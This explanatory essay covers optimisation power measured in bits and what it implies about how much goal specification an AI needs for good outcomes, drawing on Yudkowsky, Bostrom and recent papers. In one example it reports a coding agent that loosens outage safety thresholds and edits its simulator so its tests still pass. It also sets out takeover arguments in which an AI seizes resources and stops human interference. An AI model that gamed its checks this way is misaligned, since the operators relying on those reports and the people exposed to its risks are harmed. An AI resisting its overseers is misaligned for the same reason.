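# Optimisation power and how much steering an AI needs for its outcomes to be good for humans

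## The question and the terms it needs

Optimisation power is a measure of how strongly something steers the world towards particular results. It is the improbability, in bits, of a result if nothing had been aiming at it, a definition that goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have since used the idea to ask how much the makers of a powerful AI must do to ensure that the outcomes it steers towards are good for humans.

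A small example can introduce most of the terms. A street has four buildings, two on the north side and two on the south, each with a front door and a back door. A delivery robot carries a parcel along the street and stops at one of the eight doors. The customer works in one of the buildings, and either of its doors will do.

### Outcomes, preferences and probabilities

An outcome is one complete way things can turn out. On the street, it is the door where the robot stops. Realistic outcomes are far larger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the outcome of a software-writing agent as the whole run of future requests, incoming data and test logs, and suggests that describing one such outcome might take terabytes.

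A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, a ranking is an ordering if one of any two different outcomes always ranks higher than the other, and if C beats A whenever C beats B and B beats A. (Many authors also allow ties, such as the customer's indifference between front and back door.) An ordering doesn't include how much better one outcome is than another, which can be represented by a utility or reward function that gives each outcome a number. An agent needs something of the kind to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a good result and a 60% chance of a slightly better one.

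A probability distribution over outcomes gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The most important distribution here is the default distribution, or baseline, which gives the probabilities outcomes would have without the optimising process. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) interprets it either as beliefs about what happens if the agent does nothing or as beliefs about what happens if it takes some standard action. Suppose a robot on the street has its steering disconnected and is equally likely to drift to a halt at any of the eight doors. Each door then has a default probability of 1/8.

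A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence about the particular case. If the makers know nothing about the customer, their prior for "she works in the north-west building" is 1/4. A prior is easy to confuse with the default distribution, partly because some papers use the word differently. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses "prior" for the starting distribution over states of the world. Papers also differ on whose uncertainty a prior represents. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) it is that of the AI's designer, while in other work it is the AI's own. Some of the designer's uncertainty is about facts, but she may also be unsure about her own preferences. She could spell them out given enough time, but until she does, she does not know which written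 specification would match them.

Nobody writes out their preferences in full, so an AI is given a proxy objective, a goal that only approximates what its designers want. Designers may code this objective by hand or fit a neural network to people's choices between pairs of results, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent at an electricity company that is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase its reward but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

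### Counting in bits

One bit is one halving of probability. An event with a chance of 1/2 carries one bit, and an event with a chance of 1/4 carries two. Ten bits correspond to a chance of 1/1,024, about one in a thousand, and twenty bits to about one in a million. In general, an event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Independent probabilities multiply, so their bits add. For example, picking out one street among 1,024 takes 10 bits and picking out one building among four takes 2 more, for a total of 12.

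Measuring information in bits weights outcomes by their probability, so the result can differ from a simple count of outcomes. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, describe drawing two marbles from an urn, where each marble has a 1/2 chance of being blue and smaller chances of being one of three other colours. Learning that neither marble is blue rules out only 7 of the 16 possible colour pairs, but those seven have a combined probability of 3/4. The remaining pairs have a combined probability of 1/4, so the news provides two bits of information.

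Bits also don't measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay describes a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and no one knows which way it points. Forcing it to the right setting takes one bit of optimisation, the same as forcing a coin to land heads.

Two further quantities come up constantly in the technical work. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the drifting robot stops at each of eight doors with probability 1/8, and a steered robot stops at one of two doors with probability 1/2 each, then each door still in play has become four times as likely, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. (In general it is the average of log₂(new probability ÷ old probability), taken over the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the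 nat, about 1.44 bits.)

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, an urn holds objects in four equally common colours, and we have a black-and-white photograph of one of them. If each colour has its own shape, we can tell the colour from the photograph, and the mutual information between shape and colour is 2 bits. It is zero if every shape comes in every colour equally often.

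Alignment theorists consider the mutual information between what people want and what the AI's objective rewards. Marklund and colleagues show that a fixed-length message from the designer must contain at least as many bits as the mutual information between the true reward function and the proxy built from that message. The message can be much longer than this minimum. For example, a thousand words of instructions that never indicate the building carry no information about which building the customer meant.

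### Power, steering and information on one street

Optimisation power concerns the robot and its own ranking of the doors. Suppose the factory draws a ranking of all eight doors by lot, builds it into the robot, and the robot then reaches its top-ranked door. A drifting robot would have stopped there one time in eight, so the delivery shows 3 bits of power. Had the robot managed only its second choice, the default probability of doing at least that well would have been 2/8, and the power 2 bits. The customer appears nowhere in this calculation. Yudkowsky drew the same separation in *Optimization* (2008), where he noted that powerful optimisers need not share one preference ordering and that some possible minds steer towards regions that are not good. (Usage still varies. The research group Dovetail, for one, reserves "optimization power" for a rate, the amount of optimisation per unit of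 time.)

The steering needed depends on the customer and the street. Two of the eight doors suit her, and a drifting robot reaches one of them with probability 1/4, so a good delivery needs 2 bits of steering. This figure is the same whether the robot is strong or weak.

Specification information connects the two. It is the mutual information between the customer's wish and the robot's ranking, and it is zero when the ranking is drawn at random. This robot therefore takes the parcel to the right building one time in four, as often as a robot with no steering, even though it has 3 bits of power and a good delivery needs only 2 bits of steering.

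The makers can do better by fitting switches that the customer sets. One switch sets which side of the street the robot ranks first, and a second sets which end. The robot below always reaches the door it ranks first, and each of the four buildings is equally likely to be the customer's.

| How the robot gets its ranking | Power by its own ranking | Information about the customer's wish | Chance of the right building |
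|---|---|---|---|
| By lot at the factory | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 in 4 |
| Side switch only, the rest by lot | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| Both switches | 3 bits | 2 bits | certain |
| Both switches, one wired backwards | 3 bits | 2 bits | none |

The miswired robot has all the information about what the customer wants, since anyone who knew about the fault could work out the right building from its ranking. Yet the robot always goes to the wrong building, so information about what people want is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable result here. Power also matters, because a robot with two working switches but a dead motor drifts and reaches the right building one time in four.

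*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a formal counterpart to the robot with a ranking drawn by lot. Marklund and colleagues call a reward function uninformed if it has zero mutual information with both the true reward and the environment. One example is a neural network with random, untrained weights that turns camera images into scores. They contrast two humanoid robots. If an untrained network chooses the first robot's actions directly, the robot probably falls over and lies there. The second robot is superintelligent and maximises the scores from an untrained network, so it has enormous power but no information about anyone's wishes. It uses everything it knows about the world to bring about whatever arrangement scores highest, and that arrangement may look nothing like the world people live in.

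In the street example, the steering needed and the information that guarantees a good delivery are both 2 bits. The same paper derives this match for a simplified case in which safe outcomes are scattered at random and each is equally likely to be picked. The number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome is then the logarithm of one over the safe share, here log₂(8/2). The two figures differ once some outcomes may turn out to be unreachable. If the customer's building might be locked, the robot also needs to know where she would like the parcel to go instead, so the specification grows while the share of good doors stays the same.

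An objective is usually a proxy that is right about most things, which puts it between an objective with no information and a perfect one. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains run straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two ways of diverting one of them, and 0 to diverting both, which makes them crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings, but it assigns 1.0 to the crash.

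In the model, a number *k*, which is not in bits, sets the agent's optimising power. A higher *k* shifts more probability towards what the agent values. One rule for the shift multiplies each setting's starting probability by *e* raised to the power *k* times the agent's value, then rescales. Starting from four equally likely settings, the probability of a crash is 25% at *k* = 0, 31% at *k* = 1 and 70% at *k* = 10. The average value to people falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and then to 0.26. At *k* = 10 the distribution has moved less than one bit of KL divergence from where it began, so the harm does not require many bits, although with only four settings the distribution cannot move far.

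### What the default does to the numbers

Every figure for the street so far depends on a drifting robot stopping at each door equally often. Suppose people have paved the street so that it slopes towards the customer's building. A drifting robot now ends up at one of her two doors seven times in eight, and at each of the six other doors one time in forty-eight. The steering needed drops from 2 bits to about 0.2. The robot with the ranking drawn by lot has the same motor and destination as before, but if its favourite door is in another building, its power rises from 3 bits to log₂ 48, or about 5.6. Choosing a ranking by lot is also now worse than not steering, since it gets the robot to the right building one time in four, while drifting gets it there seven times in eight.

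The slope represents the fact that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Marklund and colleagues build their definition of catastrophe on this fact, using two reference points. Baseline value is what people get if no one deploys the AI and the world continues from its present, partly arranged state. Orthogonal value is what people would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the paper's toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero.

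*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) considers a result so good that it would take "a million random tries" to match, and asks what exactly a random try is. Researchers dispute how much steering a good outcome needs largely because the number of bits depends on what they take as the default. The number can be small if they start from the world as people have arranged it, but it is enormous if they start from an arbitrary arrangement of matter, though the definition of a bit is the same in both cases.

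## Optimisation measured by the improbability of its result (2008)

Yudkowsky wanted the measure in order to make sense of an odd kind of prediction. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. He can't predict the drive the way an astronomer predicts the planets, by running a model forward from their current positions, and he hardly needs to know the starting point. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

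Yudkowsky illustrates such a belief with chess. He plays too weakly to tell the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from those of an ordinary grandmaster. Asked to guess either player's next move, he would name whatever looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is stronger is therefore about the final position, where he assigns more probability to wins for Kasparov.

Readers objected that plenty of dull things also have predictable ends. A pinball drops into the hole at the bottom of the machine whatever it bounces off on the way. Under a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a commenter added that nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but everybody expects about half of many tosses to land heads. The coin is the easier case to answer, because nearly all long sequences of tosses are about half heads. In 10,000 tosses, the chance of getting between 49%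 and 51% heads is about 95%, so the prediction rules out very little. The airport, by contrast, is one of thousands of places where a car turning at random might end up. A measure of optimisation therefore has to register how small the target is. (The pinball scores zero if gravity is part of the default, since the ball then reaches the hole anyway.)

### From a ranking to a number of bits

The recipe in *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power* needs a preference ordering and a measure on the space of outcomes, which is a rule for how much weight each outcome carries. In a finite space, one can simply count outcomes. First, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the process achieved. Next, divide the weight of that set by the weight of the whole space, which gives the probability that a random draw would do as well or better. Then take the base-2 logarithm of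 the reciprocal. If *o* is the outcome achieved,

power = log₂(1 / probability of an outcome ranked at least as high as *o*).

One reader applied the measure to a puzzle like a tiny Rubik's cube, with eight equally likely states. One state is the solution, another is second-best, and the other six tie for worst. As with the delivery robot and its eight doors, a machine scores 3 bits for reaching the best state and 2 bits for the second-best. It scores 0 bits for leaving the puzzle in any of the six tied states, because all eight states are at least as good as those.

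In a larger example, a caretaker is shutting a school's twenty windows before a storm. Left to the wind, each window would be equally likely to be open or shut, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns. She cares only about how many windows are shut, and she shuts eighteen before the rain starts. There are 190 patterns with eighteen windows shut, 20 with nineteen and 1 with all twenty, so 211 patterns are at least as good as hers. That is about one in 5,000, which gives her an optimisation power of 12.3 bits.

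| Windows shut | Patterns at least as good | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.8 bits |
| 15 | 21,700 | 5.6 bits |
| 18 | 211 | 12.3 bits |
| 20 | 1 | 20 bits |

The measure needs the ranking because improbability alone would make every result look optimised. Any exact pattern of open and shut windows has a probability of about one in a million, including whatever pattern the wind leaves. If the caretaker had wanted to air the building, the same eighteen shut windows would be close to the worst possible result, and her optimisation power would be almost exactly zero.

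Bits from independent tasks add, so two schools with eighteen windows shut in each score 24.6 bits in total. The reader with the puzzle found this strange, since a machine that solves the puzzle twice scores 6 bits but is no stronger than before. The reader proposed using "optimization pressure" for what the machine exerts in one run, and "power" for the average over the results it tends to produce. A machine that stops at the second-best state with probability *p*, and otherwise solves the puzzle, would have a power of 3 − *p* bits. Three runs that score 2, 2 and 3 bits suggest an average of 7/3, but the machine may have been unlucky and its long-run average could be close to 3.

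*Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which is made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle of any kind, but a few would make a better car, so the Corolla is highly optimised without being optimal. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly for a real object like this, and Yudkowsky accepted that the same is true of most problems. He offered the measure as an ideal to approximate, much as statisticians treat exact Bayesian updating over every hypothesis.

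### Entropy, evidence and message length

In physics, the entropy of a state such as "a litre of warm air" depends on how many microscopic arrangements fit that description. Optimisation power can be measured similarly, by counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The school starts with 20 bits of entropy, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible window patterns. The 211 patterns at least as good as the caretaker's result have 7.7 bits, and the difference of 12.3 bits is her optimisation power. Yudkowsky calls this difference negentropy relative to a preference ordering.

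The second law of thermodynamics still holds, because the caretaker warms the air as she works. In the earlier example, forcing the switch to the setting that saves the world means dumping one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. People care about the switch but not the photon, so by their ranking the world has become more orderly. Yudkowsky argues that if they cared equally about every physical detail, the second law would make optimisation impossible.

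The measure can also be used to work out how surprised an observer should be at a result if nothing was optimising for it. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimiser, but the observer first needs to know the ranking. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *Optimization*, warned that without some limit on the preferences we consider, any behaviour can count as the optimisation of something. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty when he asks how we know, if thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, that no mind wanted exactly that string.

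His answer uses minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor that favours the theory giving the shortest total message, including the statement of the theory itself. Reporting thirty coin flips takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted that exact string takes the same 30 bits to specify it, plus more to say that the mind exists, so the theory doesn't shorten the message.

Saying that a driver always goes to the airport can take fewer bits than listing where each journey ended, if there are enough journeys. Suppose a car might end up at any of 1,024 places in the city, so that reporting one destination takes 10 bits and reporting ten takes 100. It might take 20 bits to say that the driver has a fixed destination and reliably gets there, and 10 more to name the airport. If all ten journeys end at the airport, this 30-bit message saves 70 bits. After only one journey, it would be 20 bits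 longer than reporting the destination directly.

This is why the observer has to infer preferences from part of the same evidence. The observer can guess from the first journey where the driver wants to go, but can test that guess only against later journeys. In Yudkowsky's account, some of the evidence is used up in establishing that there is an optimiser, some in identifying its target and some in estimating its power. The theory is useful only if it predicts the remaining evidence well enough to make up for what was used. He told Hanson that this usually works in practice because most things worth calling optimisers keep their preferences for longer than the gaps between our observations. Things of the same kind, such as humans, also tend to want similar things.

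A theory about goals must also be more useful than simpler descriptions. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it "wants" to. Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can disturb the system and still predict where it will end up, though we can't predict how it will get there. Whether a system passes this test depends partly on the observer, since a mind able to model every neuron in a human brain might never need to mention human goals.

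The number of bits can differ from the strength of the evidence for an optimiser, and one reader compared confusing the two to a familiar mistake about p-values. The measure uses a tail probability, which is the chance of doing at least this well with no optimiser. Bayesian updating needs the probability of the actual result, both with an optimiser and without one. If we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though its tail probability is only 1/1,024.

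The school example gives a less extreme case. With no caretaker, the chance of exactly eighteen shut windows is about 0.00018. Suppose our caretaker is so thorough that she leaves exactly two windows open only once in 100,000 visits. Eighteen shut windows are then about 18 times as likely if the wind was responsible as if she was, even though the result scores 12.3 bits. The reader accepted that the reasoning works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Yudkowsky's method can include beliefs about how powerful an optimiser would be, but those beliefs must come from something other than the tail probability.

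### Power and effort

A reader of *Optimization* objected that if only the result matters, the winning method is often to try everything. Another, whom the replies call Tim, complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the search space. The best of *N* random tries will typically land around the top 1/*N* of the space, which is worth about log₂ *N* bits. Random search therefore needs about a million tries to reach twenty bits, and twice as many for each further bit. A clever method might find an equally good result in twenty steps and would get the same score.

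Defenders of the measure later replied that a score applies to a particular system with its own hardware and deadline, so an exhaustive search that is still running at the deadline has achieved nothing. This makes the score well defined, but it means the score can't be used to compare search methods in general, as the critics wanted.

A reader called Toby made the complaint more precise with two tasks, each of which requires an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so the song scores lower, even though writing a good song is hard and a few lines of code can print ten million ones. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a human sees the pattern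 at once. It would be the harder task for someone who tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed. He would account for the human sense of what is impressive by combining optimisation power with facts about how humans search.

Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to a reader named David, who thought that finding the highest peak among many hills should count for more than climbing a single hill. He said that this was a question about effort, and that what takes effort for one mind may be trivial for another. He added that if an easy solution meant no optimisation was involved, then draughts would need none, because a program can now play it perfectly from the opening position. Some readers thought he believed that draughts needs no optimisation, and objected. He explained that he considers the program the most powerful possible optimiser for the game, though perhaps not the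 most efficient, and that it doesn't matter that the program is deterministic.

A later commenter summed up the distinction he or she had been blurring for years. Power is what we can see of a mind's effect on the world without asking how it searches. Effort, which people also call optimisation pressure, depends on the searcher and on the cost of each step. (This is a different use of "pressure" from the one proposed for the puzzle machine, and writers still use the word in both ways.)

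A low score doesn't show that an AI leaves the rest of the world alone. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. This AI can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around the Sun to power its search for any sign that it has been tricked.

### From power to intelligence

Hanson also asked what separates optimisation power from wealth, since rich people achieve unlikely goals too. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous forgotten bank account. He could then bring about many things that Einstein couldn't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant AI can achieve little if it runs on a computer that has no way to affect anything outside itself.

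Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits are not intelligence, and his essay the following day defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, describes measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power either by the resources used or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the system. By the first measure, the village idiot's fortune counts against him. Evolution's use of millions of species over a billion years likewise counts against it, which is why Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards even though it produced the butterfly.

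"Cross-domain" refers to breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could likewise only play chess. If Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted it.

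Other researchers had already emphasised parts of this definition. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence by success across a wide range of environments, and Ray Kurzweil, who stresses the use of limited resources, including time.

Dividing by resources was the weakest part. Hanson thought it made little sense and recommended the economist's production function, which describes how output on a task changes as each input changes. Yudkowsky replied that this requires a way to value the output, which is hard when the output is a scientific hypothesis or a plan to rescue an economy. He added that creative minds tend to skip the intermediate steps an economist would measure. Hanson was not persuaded, and he seems right about the division itself. Bits are logarithms, so 20 bits in one hour and 40 bits in two hours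 give the same ratio, although the second result is about a million times less probable.

It is also unclear what belongs in the denominator. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* argued that something is a resource only if the agent could have used it for another goal. If so, it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent uses resources to pursue everything it ultimately wants, because it has no other goal to use them for. In a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, posted by MinibearRex in 2012, Richard Kennaway considered counting bits per second, but pointed out that the score would then rise with clock speed, and that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

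*Optimization* considers only an AI's power, not its intelligence, when assessing whether it will help or harm people. If a machine takes over the internet, builds molecular factories and wipes out humanity, the harm is the same whether or not the machine was really intelligent. An AI with very little power can't do much harm or good.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since described intelligence as a combination of prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for their book, explains that good predictors tend to agree with one another. For example, any capable model will predict that a webcam pointed at the sky will show blue, grey or black. But two equally powerful optimisers can steer towards different outcomes, because they can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders.

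## Why a small target suggested a low prior for good outcomes (2008–2014)

Powerful optimisers may be able to rank outcomes in any order, but Yudkowsky argued in a series of essays from 2007 onwards that very few of those orders would be good for people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks whether doom is the default outcome of building a machine far more intelligent than people. On both accounts, good outcomes are a small target in a very large space, which suggests that an AI will miss them unless someone takes great care over its goal.

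### A wish with missing parts

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that optimises without having a mind. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome escapes a reset, and the user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If the pump resets 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads. In general, an outcome's new probability is proportional to its default probability multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset.

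In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he uses a photograph to identify her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has a button for users who regret a wish, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. But this only favours futures in which nobody presses the button, and a burning beam kills the user as he reaches for it.

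He could have forbidden explosions, but then his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and he would rather the family dog survived too. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can tell in advance which values they will need to judge the path the pump finds.

One reader objected that only wishes for very improbable things are unsafe. Suppose the mother has a one-in-100 chance of getting out alive by default, and a one-in-a-million chance of being thrown out by an explosion. If the user asks only that she end up outside, the pump keeps both outcomes in their original proportion, so a rescue is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. If he instead rewards distance so heavily that an explosion is a million times as likely as a rescue to escape a reset, the explosion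 becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue. The first wish takes about 6.6 bits of optimisation, while an explosion is a 20-bit result when outcomes are ranked by distance. The reader seems right that a mild wish can be safe even if it leaves out most of what the user cares about, but Yudkowsky's warning applies to wishes that take much more optimisation.

The essay also claims that the shortest message capturing all of a person's judgements, though finite, is long. But the length of this message doesn't determine how much steering a good outcome needs. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and half of them, chosen at random, are winners. A full list of the winners takes about a million bits, one for each ticket. Yet a ticket bought at random wins half the time, so winning needs only one bit of steering. Complicated values therefore don't guarantee a small target, and the argument also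 needs some reason to think that most outcomes are bad.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said the essay was about how much has to go into a superintelligent machine's goals. He rejected the reading that such a machine would struggle to understand or predict what people value. It might describe human morality perfectly and still pursue something else.

### When one missing value ruins the rest

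*Value is Fragile* (2009) gives Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that most outcomes are bad. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals in reliable detail. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the wish not to do the same thing over and over might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.

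Some readers expected any intelligent agent to develop boredom on its own, because an agent stuck repeating one action will fail at most tasks. Yudkowsky answered with the trade-off between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (using the best one found so far). An agent that wants to hear the best song has a reason to try many songs, but once further searching isn't worth the time, it has every reason to play the best one it has found for ever. People, however, want some novelty for its own sake, even when they don't expect to find anything better.

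He gives two other examples. One mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but doesn't care whether either is really happening. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so it can't enjoy them (he isn't sure such a mind is possible). He claims that losing any one of several values would be enough to ruin the future, but not that this is true of every value.

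Whether losing one value would ruin the future depends on how values combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten values. If its worth is the average of the scores, dropping one score to 0 lowers that average by at most 0.1, but if its worth is the product, a single 0 makes the whole future worthless. The boredom example makes the product seem plausible for at least some values, but it doesn't show how many. Yudkowsky said a full defence of his claim would draw on about three-quarters of his earlier posts, so the essay mostly states and illustrates it.

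*In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which he had published eleven days earlier, suggests that the list might be short. He puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top and says that losing any one of them would cost most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few things, people might want to befriend it. That is a wider target than values inherited in detail from human morals.

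Yudkowsky also anticipates a reader who would be happy to leave the future to beings with quite different values. He says he too would welcome a civilisation of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't imagine. But wanting such variety is itself a human value, and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to create it.

### Almost any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is meant to show that we can't rely on an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous to also work out which goals are worth having. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to the ability Yudkowsky's measure was designed to capture.

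Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, he argues, an agent could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

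Müller and Cannon (2021) think the wider argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that people will lose control of superintelligent AI seems to need general intelligence, which might include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while orthogonality seems to need only skill at reaching goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument survives the distinction. Bostrom's version has a fairly direct answer, because an AI good enough at planning could take control whether or not it counts as generally intelligent. An AI could also reflect on its goals and decide to keep them, because keeping them is usually the better choice by the standard of those goals.

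Yudkowsky had already described the range of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). On his imaginary map, all humans fit in a tiny dot because they are one species with a shared brain design. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He argues that, for the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that they all do something has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true.

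### The argument in steps

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom never sets out his default-outcome argument carefully and hedges most of its claims. Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, likewise gives its conclusion as the claim that catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome. Put together with Yudkowsky's essays, the argument runs roughly as follows:

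1. A highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal.
2. The first such AI could become powerful enough to decide what happens to the world.
3. For most goals, it would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering.
4. Human values have many parts, and losing any one of several crucial parts would leave a future with almost no worth.
5. So only a tiny share of possible goals would lead a powerful AI to a good outcome.
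6. Unless someone selects the AI's goal with care, the chance that it is a good one is about as small as that share.
7. So the default outcome is bad.

The second premise allows a single flawed goal to do so much damage. One of Yudkowsky's readers agreed that relentless optimisation of a slightly wrong goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one AI gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. If many AIs with different goals had to compete, none of them could arrange everything to serve its own goal.

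Bostrom calls the third premise instrumental convergence. For example, an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, and people are both a source of useful matter and a possible threat to its plans. Gallow tested the idea with decision theory by drawing an AI's desires at random and asking which choices became more likely than chance. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve the AI's present desires and offer more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. Part of the reason is that something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting, just as most people could use a billion dollars but few try to become billionaires.

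If Gallow is right, the third premise is weaker than it looks, at least when we know nothing about the AI's desires or the decisions it will face. But he accepts the sixth premise for the sake of argument. The step from a claim about possible goals to a prior depends mainly on that premise, which the texts mostly leave implicit.

### Bits and priors are the same number

If *p* is the default probability of a good outcome, the steering needed is −log₂ *p* bits. If someone says that a good outcome has a prior of one in a million and someone else says that it needs 20 bits of steering, they have made the same claim. The second statement sounds more technical, but it adds no evidence to the first. (This takes the prior to be the default probability, with nothing yet known about the particular system.)

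The real disagreement is therefore about the default, which made such a difference on the sloping street. Suppose that a good outcome requires an AI to have all of twenty human values, and that each value is either present or absent. If a coin toss settles each one, the chance of getting all twenty is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The same twenty values could be far more likely to occur together in the systems that developers would plausibly build. Perhaps developers train these systems on human writing and choices, so that the values tend to be copied together or lost together. If half the systems end up with all twenty, a good outcome needs only one bit of steering. (The figure of one half is invented, but nothing in the description of the twenty values rules it out.)

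| Where the AI's values come from | Chance of all twenty | Steering needed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate coin toss for each value | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits |
| Systems developers would plausibly build (invented figure) | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

Both rows have the same set of good outcomes and the same fragility, because an AI that lacks even one value still fails. They differ by 19 bits because the developers' ordinary methods already provide that much selection.

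Someone might reasonably be unsure which default to use. If they give each row a 50% chance of being right, they should average the probabilities, which gives a prior of about one in four, or 2 bits. Averaging the bits instead would give 10.5 bits, or a prior of about one in 1,400, which is far too low. Someone who gives the second row only a 10% chance should still have a prior of about one in 20. To keep a prior near one in a million, they have to be almost certain that nothing like the second row is true.

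### How much a limited selection can do

Now suppose that the coin-toss default is right and the makers can supply some selection but not all 20 bits. Selecting with *s* bits means restricting the outcome to a set that had a default probability of 2⁻ˢ. The good outcomes inside that set can't have more default probability than all the good outcomes together, so

probability of a good outcome after selection = (default probability of outcomes both good and selected) / 2⁻ˢ ≤ *p* × 2ˢ.

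Each bit can at most double the chance of a good outcome. If a good outcome needs 20 bits and the makers select with 15, the chance is at most 2¹⁵/2²⁰, or 1 in 32. In the example, the makers reach this chance if they ensure that 15 of the 20 values are present and leave the other 5 to coin tosses.

The bound gives the best case, which the makers reach only if they aim every bit correctly. If they fix fifteen values but mistakenly set one of them to be absent, they have still selected with 15 bits, but the chance of a good outcome is zero. If they fix the fifteen values at random, the chance of getting them all right is one in 32,768, and the chance that the remaining five also come out right is one in 32. The overall chance is then about one in a million, the same as with no selection.

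The limit also has to apply on every occasion, not just on average. Suppose a team supplies all 20 bits correctly three times in four and does nothing the rest of the time. It averages 15 bits but gets a good outcome about three-quarters of the time, compared with 1 time in 32 if it supplied exactly 15 bits on every occasion.

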